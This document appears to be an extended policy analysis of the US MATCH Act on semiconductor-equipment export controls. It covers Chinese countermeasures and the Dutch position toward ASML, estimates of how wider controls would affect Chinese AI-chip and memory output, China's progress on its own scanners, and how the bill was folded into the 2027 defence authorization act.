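China already had several ways to retaliate. The table combines details from The Next Web, CSIS, IO+ and Sjoerdsma's answers.

| Date | Chinese measure | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony | Suspended for a year in November 2025, but exporters still needed licences |
| April 2025 | Restrictions on exports of seven medium and heavy rare earths | Partly suspended in November 2025 |
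| 31 December 2025 | Announcement of export controls on silver | |
| 7 April 2026 | Order No. 834, on the security of industrial and supply chains | |
| First half of 2026 | Decree against foreign extraterritorial laws | Authorities announced a list of foreign organisations and people that help to apply such laws |

China adopted the mineral controls before Baumgartner introduced the bill. Order No. 834 appeared five days after the bill's introduction, probably too soon to be a response. The order combines existing powers under a system that more than 15 agencies monitor, and lets them act against companies they consider harmful to China's supply chains.

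The decree is the more direct threat to toolmakers. Sjoerdsma said it lets China respond to foreign laws it considers unlawful with countermeasures that can apply outside China. IO+ reports that foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions could face heavy penalties under decrees adopted in 2026.

Suppose ASML has a contract to maintain a scanner at a SMIC factory. If BIS forbids the work, ASML risks Chinese penalties for breaking the contract if it stops and American penalties if it continues. If the Dutch government itself banned the work, ASML would be obeying the law of its own country, and a Chinese decree against extraterritorial laws might not apply. China could still punish the Netherlands, which, according to CSIS, relies on critical Chinese imports for its advanced manufacturing.

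This gives the Dutch government a reason to avoid both rejecting and adopting the US controls. Rejecting them could leave ASML caught between two legal systems, while adopting them would make the Netherlands a more obvious target for Chinese retaliation. The risk of retaliation was hard to dismiss after the Nexperia dispute in 2025, when Chinese countermeasures stopped car production as far away as Mexico. Sjoerdsma declined to tell parliament what countermeasures he expected.

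China has also shown that threats over minerals can win concessions from Washington. The United States suspended its affiliates rule in November 2025 in a deal that also paused Chinese controls on rare earths. If the equipment controls were written into law, the administration could not offer them in a similar deal without Congress. That might make retaliation less useful to China, or it might make a dispute harder to end.

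### Does pressure bring allies into line?

Moolenaar thinks the 2019 EUV case proves that pressure works. In his April letter to Secretary Rubio, which the House Select Committee on China published, he credited the first Trump administration with "successfully pressing the Netherlands" to stop EUV shipments to China. He called the result the most important chokepoint in the technology competition between the United States and China and estimated that it had set China back at least seven years.

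The result has lasted, but the pressure differed from the MATCH Act's. Washington had no law to invoke, so it relied on diplomacy and an intelligence report for the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. If the intelligence changed Rutte's mind, Sjoerdsma could cite the same episode as an example of cooperation out of conviction, but the published accounts do not establish that it did. The request was also modest by later standards, since the Netherlands gave up a single sale.

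In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, after the United States had restricted its own companies. Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment* describes the first Dutch licence requirements as a response to US pressure and says the government has expanded them several times since. No law set a deadline for the allies to act. Each chose which tools to control, and the Dutch initially left out ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i lithography machines.

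The closest precedent for the MATCH Act is how the Dutch government responded to BIS's claim of authority over some sales of those two models. It introduced its own licence requirement and so regained the decision on whether to allow those sales. This supports the sponsors' theory that an ally will act to stop Washington from acting in its place. But the Dutch did not ban the sales and continued to approve some of the NXT:1980i, so the American rule did not produce the outcome that Congress wanted.

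The Dutch did not impose the general ban on servicing that the Biden administration sought in 2024. This gives the sponsors some reason to think that further persuasion would fail too.

The Dutch campaign against the bill in 2026 is weak evidence of whether the Netherlands would comply if it became law. A government that intended to comply would still fight the bill beforehand, because even a failed campaign might win a longer deadline or a shorter list of tools. So far the threat has encouraged the Dutch to look for support in Paris and Brussels, but it has not driven them out of American-led cooperation, as their signature on Pax Silica shows.

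The publicity, however, has made it harder for the Dutch government to yield to American pressure. In 2019 it could let ASML's EUV licence lapse quietly. After parliament's nearly unanimous motion, a minister who began refusing licences to meet an American deadline would have to explain the decision to members who had called the bill unacceptable. Writing the threat into law makes it more credible, but also makes it public, and the earlier agreements were easier to reach because they were handled discreetly.

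The Dutch response may have depended more on cost than on whether the United States used persuasion or coercion. The Netherlands gave up one EUV sale in 2019 and accepted limits on some scanners in 2023 and 2024, but the MATCH Act could cost ASML most of its business in China, including work on machines it has already delivered. If so, the United States would have a better chance with a narrower request. In April, Moolenaar asked the Dutch, at a minimum, to treat the NXT:1965i as strictly as the NXT:1980i. That would require a small change to existing Dutch licensing rules, without banning servicing or changing who decides on exports.

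## How far wider controls would slow Chinese chipmaking

A ban on new immersion scanners would probably do little to China's output of AI chips for the next two or three years, because Chinese factories already own far more of these machines than their advanced production lines need. Restrictions on memory factories and on servicing could affect output sooner. Any estimate is rough, since neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes how many AI chips it makes or what share of them work.

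### Output and yield in 2026

Huawei designs more of China's AI chips than any other company and sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, and each is much more powerful. Epoch converts both totals into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

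Some of Huawei's output still depends on foreign parts. In its December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China cited a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found logic dies (the silicon that does the calculating) from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch expects Huawei to build another 430,000 of these chips in 2026 from stockpiled and smuggled memory, and then run out of the stockpile.

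Estimates of SMIC's capacity for advanced chips vary widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), Nikkei's sources put the whole country's output below 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. The sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, and some mentioned a target of another 500,000 by 2030. Hua Hong's new line adds only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

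How much capacity SMIC has for AI chips depends heavily on which estimate of its total capacity is right. If it makes 40 million phone processors a year for Huawei, each the size of the Kirin 9020 (137 square millimetres), and 70% of them work, it needs about 10,000 wafers a month for phones. That leaves plenty for AI chips if SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month, but takes more than half its capacity if it can process fewer than 20,000.

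Chinese chipmaking capacity appears to be short. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited production as a more immediate constraint than chip design. The Select Committee cited a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour. SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), though that figure includes its older factories.

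Yield is just as uncertain. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* repeats an older CSIS estimate that about 20% of SMIC's 7-nanometre AI dies worked. Tom's Hardware gives a similar figure for SMIC's dies for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives a more favourable figure, a defect density of about 0.14 per square centimetre.

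These figures are easier to compare after adjusting for the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, then:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

The 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. A 20% yield at that size implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre. Epoch reports that Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. At the same defect density, 38% of the smaller dies would work, and at James's lower density, 57% would.

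The smaller dies also help with a problem that TechInsights raised in March. Its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that SMIC's newest process, N+3, worked for phone processors but that its yields were too low for much larger AI chips. Huawei has avoided very large dies by joining two moderately sized ones, and Epoch reports that one version of the 950 was in mass production in the first quarter.

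### What one immersion scanner can produce

The estimate below shows how many Ascend 950 chips a factory could make with one immersion scanner's time over a year. It assumes:

- **Speed:** 200 exposures an hour, averaged over the whole year. ASML rates the NXT:2050i at 295 wafers an hour, and James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, gives 330 for its flagship, but factories lose time to maintenance, setup and repeated work.
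- **Exposures:** 35 immersion exposures for each finished wafer. SMIC does not publish the number, and heavier multipatterning would raise it.
- **Dies:** 143 complete dies of 400 square millimetres on each wafer, of which 38% work.
- **Packaging:** two dies in each chip, with 80% of the assembled chips working. Epoch uses the same packaging yield for earlier Ascend chips.

At 200 exposures an hour for 8,760 hours, the scanner makes 1.75 million exposures a year, enough for about 50,000 wafers. Each wafer provides about 22 working chips (143 × 0.38 ÷ 2 × 0.8), for a total of about 1.1 million chips a year, equivalent to roughly 550,000 H100s.

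| Case | Exposures per hour | Die yield | Wafers per year | Ascend 950 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 200 | 38% | 50,000 | 1.1 million |
| Low yield | 200 | 20% | 50,000 | 570,000 |
| High yield | 200 | 57% | 50,000 | 1.6 million |
| Servicing lost, moderate damage | 133 | 25% | 33,000 | 480,000 |
| Servicing lost, severe damage | 100 | 20% | 25,000 | 290,000 |

No factory could run on one scanner, and the calculation leaves out every other tool, as well as the memory the chips need to work. But the result is so large that moderate errors would not change the conclusion. If each wafer needed 50 exposures instead of 35, the central estimate would still be about 760,000 chips.

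SMIC would need only about 14 scanners to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month, and China has many more. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. That number probably covers only immersion machines, since McGuire counted 90 of those in 2024. Adding earlier and later deliveries gives a stock of well over 200. The much larger figure of about 1,400 ASML machines in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) also includes dry scanners and measuring equipment.

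Most of these scanners print older chips or memory, and some are not accurate enough for good yields at 7 nanometres. But the central estimate is that China could match Nvidia's 2026 output of computing power with about 42 scanners, if it had the memory and other inputs it needed. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, treats immersion lithography as the main gap in the controls. The estimate supports that view, but it also suggests that China already has much of the equipment that the gap let through.

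A ban on sales would matter more for China's plans for 2030. Producing 100,000 advanced wafers a month requires about 24 scanners, which China could take from its existing stock. Producing another 500,000 a month would require 120 more scanners, and those are already in use elsewhere.

### If ASML stopped servicing

Without servicing, a scanner would deteriorate gradually, and its owner would have to run it more slowly or accept more faulty chips. The two servicing cases in the table illustrate this and are not forecasts. In the moderate case, the scanner loses a third of its speed and yield falls from 38% to 25%, which together cut output by 56%. In the severe case, output falls by 74%.

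TrendForce reports an assessment that China's immersion machines would deteriorate sharply within a year without ASML's maintenance. The investment firm Bernstein thought the first version of the MATCH Act would effectively cap China's advanced capacity by freezing maintenance, according to Investing.com's *Can the MATCH Act trap China's semiconductor ambitions?*. ChinaTalk calls the bill's servicing clause its "critical facet". Nobody has tested these predictions, because ASML has never stopped servicing its machines across China.

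Chinese factories would have some ways to cope. They already buy parts on the secondary market, and the AI Futures Project cites a Reuters report that about 100 recent graduates are taking lithography components apart and rebuilding them for China's EUV programme. Beijing could also have some scanners stripped for parts to keep the best ones running. If 14 scanners stayed in good condition, SMIC could keep producing 60,000 advanced wafers a month, but factories making chips for cars and appliances would close production lines.

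That would be difficult to organise because the scanners belong to competing companies and each factory adjusts its process to its own machines. Stripping machines for parts would not solve every shortage either, because the same parts wear out across the fleet. ASML also owns Cymer, which makes light sources for its scanners, so it could cut off replacements as well as engineers. A servicing ban could therefore reduce AI chip output much faster than a sales ban, but the size of the effect depends on repairs that outsiders can rarely observe.

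### Memory as the tighter limit

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that quickly supply data to the logic. According to Epoch, Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of the Ascend chips expected in 2026. Another 750,000 use slower memory, probably from CXMT, so they are less suitable for some AI work.

CXMT starts about 350,000 wafers a month, according to James. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's estimates for how many of those go to HBM at the end of each year: 5,000 in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Even with that growth, Huawei could build only about 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

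If wider controls held CXMT's HBM production at 30,000 wafers a month, Huawei would have about half as much Chinese HBM in 2028 as Epoch projects, enough for roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate uses Epoch's assumption that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. The proportional loss would be larger than a ban on new scanners would cause in logic chips over the same period, though the amount is small compared with Nvidia's output.

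Wider controls could affect more AI chip production by 2030. Epoch calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year in an optimistic case where China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. That expansion would require many more scanners. If a memory wafer takes a dozen immersion exposures, CXMT's current output occupies about 29 scanners at the speed assumed above. Epoch cites analysts who expect CXMT to triple its capacity by 2030, which would require nearly 60 more.

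Controls might hold back CXMT's HBM production less than they held back the company overall, because CXMT could convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, which takes only about 9% of its wafers in 2026. To convert a line, it would need tools for making vertical connections through the dies and for stacking them. Epoch surveyed these tools and found that controls on them are uneven. The United States restricts Lam's machines for etching the connections, but Tokyo Electron's are not controlled. The first version of the MATCH Act would have closed that gap because it named this equipment.

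The survey also found no export controls on the machines that bond dies together. Besi, a leading Dutch supplier, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. Huawei plans to use bonding to stack layers of logic as well, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Epoch does not expect an Ascend chip built this way until 2030, but lithography controls alone would not stop Huawei from making one.

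### China's own scanners

China has started to produce immersion scanners. Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters on 28 July that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, was leading the effort with teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. The plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Her source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

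Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines. In validation, a factory runs test wafers to check whether a machine is accurate and reliable enough for production.

The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to forecast when China might reach large-scale commercial production with its own machines. One method takes the date China began working on each technology and adds the time the world industry took to develop it. The other matches China's best prototype to an old ASML model and adds the years ASML needed from there. For example, it matches Yuliangsheng's 2025 immersion prototype to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a scanner capable of 7-nanometre chips eight years after that, and TSMC used immersion machines for commercial 7-nanometre production after eleven years. Adding those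 intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036 for China.

| Method | Immersion scanners for 7-nanometre chips | EUV scanners for 5-nanometre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time the industry took | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Comparison with ASML's machines | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

These dates depend almost entirely on one company's experience. China could go faster because it knows which approaches worked. ASML, for instance, tried xenon in its EUV light source before settling on tin. China can also recruit former ASML staff, copy imported machines and spend state money without waiting for customers, and AI may speed up some of the research. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030.

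Other factors could slow China's effort to build its own scanners. ASML worked with the world's best chipmakers and with suppliers that already led their fields, such as Zeiss in optics, whereas China's suppliers often came out of university research. James reports that Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist used in immersion lithography, so a Chinese scanner might still depend on Japanese chemicals.

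Domestic scanners may become useful sooner than the forecast implies. An Aishengna machine that can reliably print 28-nanometre chips, or the less demanding layers of advanced ones, could free an ASML scanner for harder work. That could help China make more 7-nanometre chips even if the Aishengna machine can't print them itself. If they pass validation, the 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 could do this well before the mid-2030s.

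China is further from making its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype, and James found in August that the machine had still produced no chips. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) described a 15-watt light source from the start-up Langdao Silex that was three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines use sources of 250 watts or more. With weaker light, a scanner takes longer to expose each wafer, so a 15-watt source would be far too slow for a commercial factory.

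Such announcements are poor evidence of production. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* warned that Chinese state funding often produces duplicate projects and sustains some for political reasons after they have failed technically.

### Etching, deposition and parts

Chinese companies have advanced much further in other tools. James's August survey found that they met 35% of domestic demand for chipmaking equipment overall. The share was over 40% in etching and deposition, and 25% in measurement and inspection.

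He gives 18% for lithography, far above the 1% in the CSIS commentary. The two figures probably cover different machines. SMEE and its spin-off AMIES sell simpler lithography tools for packaging finished chips. Those sales would raise a figure that covers all lithography tools, but they would not reduce China's need for immersion scanners.

Progress on subcomponents is harder to judge. SMEE said in November that Chinese suppliers provided more than 90% of the key components in its systems for printing wafers, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Langdao Silex also claimed 90% for its light source. These percentages do not show whether the remaining parts are easy to replace, and a scanner with 95% Chinese parts could still be impossible to build without a German lens. James found that Chinese toolmakers still relied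 on Japanese components, which the MATCH Act would restrict.

### The argument that controls buy years

Supporters of wider controls argue that lithography is hard to master. ASML needed decades, some 5,100 suppliers and close cooperation with its customers to make EUV work. China can copy a design more easily than it can acquire that experience. In the meantime, its factories depend on imported lithography machines and on the engineers and parts that keep them running. If the United States and its allies cut off new machines and servicing together, the existing fleet would shrink before China could replace it. China would then have less computing power in the years when the United States most wants to stay ahead in AI.

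SMIC's record since 2022 gives this argument considerable support. SMIC was already shipping 7-nanometre chips that year and still has no EUV machine. Epoch puts SMIC's densest process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) found that SMIC had packed transistors more tightly but remained well behind in energy efficiency. Epoch expects Huawei's AI chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

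It is hard to say how much of that gap tool controls caused. The United States also restricted sales of HBM and stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. SMIC trailed TSMC before 2019 and would still have trailed it without any controls. The clearest effect of the tool controls is that SMIC has no EUV machines, so it could not follow when TSMC moved to EUV for 5-nanometre production in 2020.

The controls on immersion scanners have a weaker record, mainly because they came late and left exceptions. After Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor in 2023, SemiAnalysis argued that the restrictions were too loose to stop China from improving. Chinese factories bought record numbers of scanners the following year. Supporters of wider controls can fairly say that this record reflects only partial controls, but stricter ones have not been tested.

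Huawei has recently done better than some supporters of wider controls expected. The Select Committee treated the planned Ascend 910D as a sign that China was going backwards. But *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought the launch of the more advanced 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. An earlier launch does not give Huawei more high-bandwidth memory, so it may affect the quality of its chips more than their number.

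### The argument that controls speed up self-sufficiency

Opponents argue that banning foreign equipment sales to China gives Chinese toolmakers customers they could not win in open competition. A new toolmaker improves by putting machines into busy factories, finding faults and fixing them. As long as a factory can buy from ASML, it has little reason to risk expensive wafers on an untested Chinese scanner. A ban removes that option, giving the Chinese toolmaker revenue and production data to build a better machine, while ASML and its competitors lose sales that help pay for their research.

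SMEE's history fits the first part of this account. It built a prototype 90-nanometre scanner in 2011 but never sold it commercially. The AI Futures Project cites a Chinese chip executive who told the Financial Times in 2023 that no manufacturer had "ever dared to activate such a machine" in its factories. Huawei began supporting Chinese toolmakers on a large scale after losing access to TSMC in 2020, and SMIC agreed to test Yuliangsheng's scanner after controls limited its supply from ASML.

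Etching is a stronger example, because Chinese companies now have sales as well as prototypes. Their share of spending in the etching market nearly quadrupled between 2021 and 2025, while the United States was restricting its own toolmakers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes how a protected home market lets Chinese firms cut costs and fund research. It recommends that the United States and its allies combine their markets, so the same reasoning can support controls if the allies act together.

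Chinese chipmakers have also gained the money to buy domestic tools. SMIC's net profit rose 123.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Chinese customers provided 90.8% of its revenue, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). James attributes part of SMIC's success to sanctions that left it with a captive market for AI chips. However, that market comes mostly from restrictions on chips rather than on tools.

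There is less evidence for the claim about Western research. SemiAnalysis found in 2024 that toolmakers were thriving two years after the main US controls began, and demand for AI chips elsewhere has so far made up for ASML's lost sales in China. The MATCH Act would put more revenue at risk than earlier rules did, and the loss would hurt toolmakers more if demand for AI chips weakened.

China also wanted its own tools long before the controls. It founded SMEE in 2002 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. Industry observers told the Global Times that domestic substitution had become irreversible whether Washington tightened or relaxed its rules. If they are right, relaxing controls would not win back the market for long, and tightening them would encourage substitution less than opponents fear.

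Which argument is stronger depends on the tool. In etching and deposition, Chinese suppliers are good enough that they would quickly gain orders under a ban. In immersion lithography, a factory that can no longer buy from ASML has almost no alternative. The MATCH Act partly follows this distinction, although the Senate bill's 75% threshold would also cover many etching tools.

Controls can reduce China's chip output while also speeding up its development of its own equipment. Suppose China would have had its own scanner capable of 7-nanometre production in 2035, but a complete ban starting in 2027 brought that forward to 2032. China would still go five years without new machines, which would reduce its output, and ASML might then face a strong Chinese competitor three years early. Whether the ban would be worthwhile depends on the value of a lead in AI during those five years.

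### Measurements that would separate the effects

Several measurements would help to show which effect is larger:

- **Domestic scanners in production.** The AI Futures Project considers this more informative than any announcement. If SMIC used dozens of Aishengna machines for chips it sold by 2028, that would favour the view that controls speed up substitution. If the machines stayed in validation, it would favour the view that lithography is too hard to copy quickly.
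- **Market share by type of tool.** Researchers could compare tools that came under control in 2022 or 2023 with similar tools that did not. If Chinese suppliers gained equally in both groups, Beijing's industrial policy would be a better explanation than the controls.
- **The condition of ASML's installed machines.** Their speed, overlay and time out of service would show how much China depends on foreign engineers. ASML has much of this information now but would lose sight of it after a servicing ban.
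- **CXMT's output of working HBM.** Wafer starts are not enough, because a stack fails if one of its dies or connections does.
- **Research spending at Western toolmakers.** A fall after they lost Chinese sales, while demand elsewhere stayed strong, would support the opponents' claim about revenue.

Comparisons by type of tool have become harder since China's domestic purchasing rule took effect in December 2025, because Chinese toolmakers would now gain sales even if the United States changed nothing. The years from 2022 to 2025 are therefore a better test of the effect of US controls.

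## The bill's route into the annual defence act, June to December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act in April, but most bills that clear a committee never reach a vote in both chambers. In July its supporters moved to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that authorises military spending and sets defence policy. On 3 December they won the last approval they needed from senior members of Congress. As of 6 December 2026, there is no public text of the combined bill and neither chamber has voted on it.

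### Why sponsors use the defence act

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, and the Senate Armed Services Committee counts the one for 2027 as the 66th. Few other bills are so certain to get a vote. A separate MATCH Act would need time on the Senate floor and, in practice, 60 votes to end debate. As part of the NDAA, it would have the support of everyone who voted for the whole act, including members who care mainly about other parts of it. Representative Bobby Scott, a Virginia Democrat, explained his vote for the 2026 act by citing a 3.8% pay rise for service members and support for his region's shipyards (Office of Congressman Bobby Scott, *Scott Votes for Defense Bill for FY26*, 2025).

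Measures attached to the annual defence act can have little to do with defence. In 2025 Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, got a housing bill into the Senate's version of the act, according to the committee's announcement, *ICYMI*.

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each write their own version of the NDAA. Members propose amendments in committee and then on the floor, and each chamber votes on its version. The leaders of the two committees then negotiate a single text. In 2026 they are the Republicans Mike Rogers and Roger Wicker and the Democrats Adam Smith and Jack Reed. The business lobby sent all four the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). If a provision falls under another committee's jurisdiction, the four normally ask that committee's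 leaders to agree to it. Export controls fall under House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. Finally, both chambers vote on the negotiated text as a whole.

When the chambers appoint a formal conference committee, their rules limit its power to add material found in neither version. In 2025 congressional leaders used a different procedure. The House put the negotiated text into a separate bill, S. 1071, and passed it on 10 December. A week later the Senate was debating whether to accept the House's amendment, according to the Congressional Record (2025). This procedure lets leaders add a provision that neither chamber has voted on, or leave out one that a chamber has passed.

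### The GAIN AI Act in 2025

In 2025, the Senate included an export control bill, the GAIN AI Act, in its version of the annual defence act (NDAA). The bill, from the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would have made companies such as Nvidia offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China. The Senate passed its NDAA by 77 votes to 20, according to *Sen. Tim Scott Applauds Passage of FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*, from the Office of Senator Tim Scott. Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act with the White House's backing, and the negotiators dropped it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), published by the technology site Paktechstan.

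A year later, at a hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and accused him of now claiming to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

The proposal did influence policy. In a statement published by the Indiana radio station WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks said the administration had built the proposal's core principles into the January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. The rule's requirement to protect supply for US customers resembles his proposal, but BIS could drop the requirement at any time, and Banks went back to Congress for a law.

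### Which version contained the MATCH Act

The House Armed Services Committee approved its NDAA for fiscal 2027 on 4 June, after heated debates on the Iran war and other subjects, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee reported its version on 11 June. The full House planned to vote on 2 July, and the Senate had not set a date, according to *Senate Moves FY 2027 NDAA Forward Amid Larger Uncertainty* (2026), a notice from the Association of Old Crows, an electronic warfare society.

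Senators began filing amendments to their committee's bill, S. 4784, in June. The Congressional Record lists these as "ordered to lie on the table," which means the Senate had not adopted them but could take them up later. On 14 July, news reports said the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips were, in Chow's words, "set to be folded" into the Senate's NDAA. At about the same time, Banks announced that he had "secured the inclusion" of his bill, one of the two on AI chips.

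About a week after those reports, the House passed its NDAA by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) described the authorised spending as a record. According to the July reports, the three export control bills were in the Senate's version, and nothing suggests that the House included the MATCH Act in its own.

The Senate's text is harder to determine. Its committee had finished work more than a month before the July reports, so the plan was probably to add the bills on the Senate floor. But the Senate was slow to take up the NDAA. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the version passed by the full House with the one passed by the Senate committee. Banks's "inclusion" in July therefore seems to have been an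 agreement among senators about what to add, made at least three months before the Senate could have voted on it.

On this evidence, neither chamber had passed an NDAA containing the MATCH Act by mid-October, and a deal between leaders put it in the December package. That gave it a weaker formal position than the GAIN AI Act, which had won a Senate vote. The difference may not matter much, because negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final text despite its 77 votes.

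### The two bills on AI chips

The AI Overwatch Act, also from Banks, would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling China their most advanced AI chips for at least 18 months. The ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which BIS already presumes it will not license, so its main effect would be to stop the administration from reversing that policy. For less advanced chips, such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to license exports individually, after certifying to Congress that they would not reduce American supply or help unauthorised users reach the chips remotely. According to Faisal, the December version also gives Congress 30 days to block such licences and restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, a provision backed by Senator Dave McCormick. To address smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make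 companies either track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or keep checking the stock.

Nvidia had begun to prepare for this kind of rule. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install software that can track processors for US government audits.

Location tracking suits chips better than chipmaking tools. A location check would reveal that a smuggler had moved a server full of AI chips to another country, but it would not show what a stationary lithography scanner is printing.

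Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills. She described their first two aims as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China." The package makes the policy more consistent than it was in February, when Congress was asking for tighter controls on tools while the administration was loosening controls on chips. However, the Commerce Department could still approve H200 sales.

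### How the mood changed in the autumn

The three bills still had opponents in November. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the defence act should pass without measures that would harm the American AI chip industry. By then Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, supported restricting chip sales to China, according to *Johnson Backs U.S. Curbs on Chip Sales to China Amid AI Rivalry* (2026), an EconoTimes summary of a CBS News report.

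Much of the momentum came from a scandal over smuggled chips. Lawmakers were investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and whether advanced chips had reached China in breach of US rules. By 24 November many Republicans were signalling support for tighter controls, possibly enough to override a veto, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. That estimate was for chip legislation in general, not the MATCH Act specifically.

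Huang spent more than 11 hours answering House members' questions in private on 1 December. Two days later he told a public hearing of Tim Scott's committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*, Newsweek).

Scott approved the addition of all three bills to the NDAA shortly before he opened that hearing. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and his was the last approval they needed, according to Faisal, who drew partly on Bloomberg's reporting. In his opening statement, Scott said of advanced chips reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut." He spoke about smuggling, foreign intermediaries and remote access but did not mention chipmaking equipment, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate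 Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

The MATCH Act therefore benefited from anger about a different problem. Nothing in the Nvidia investigation shows that ASML or Tokyo Electron broke any rule, or that stricter tool controls would have prevented the smuggling. But the investigation strengthened the sponsors' argument that Congress should not leave export controls to the administration. At the hearing, Warren asked "why our government let him do that," referring to Huang's sales to China. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would carry out all three bills, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

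### The White House's position

It is unclear whether President Trump will accept the package. In November, Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, discussed with Politico the possibility that Trump would press Republicans to abandon the new legislation. The White House had helped Nvidia defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Trump has also publicly supported Huang. Huang said at the hearing that the president had called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

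Banks has tried to make the chip bill easy for Trump to sign by presenting it as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy," since it would write existing limits on the best chips into law. The MATCH Act is harder to present this way because it would create new controls, provoke a dispute with the Netherlands and take away concessions that the administration might want to offer Beijing.

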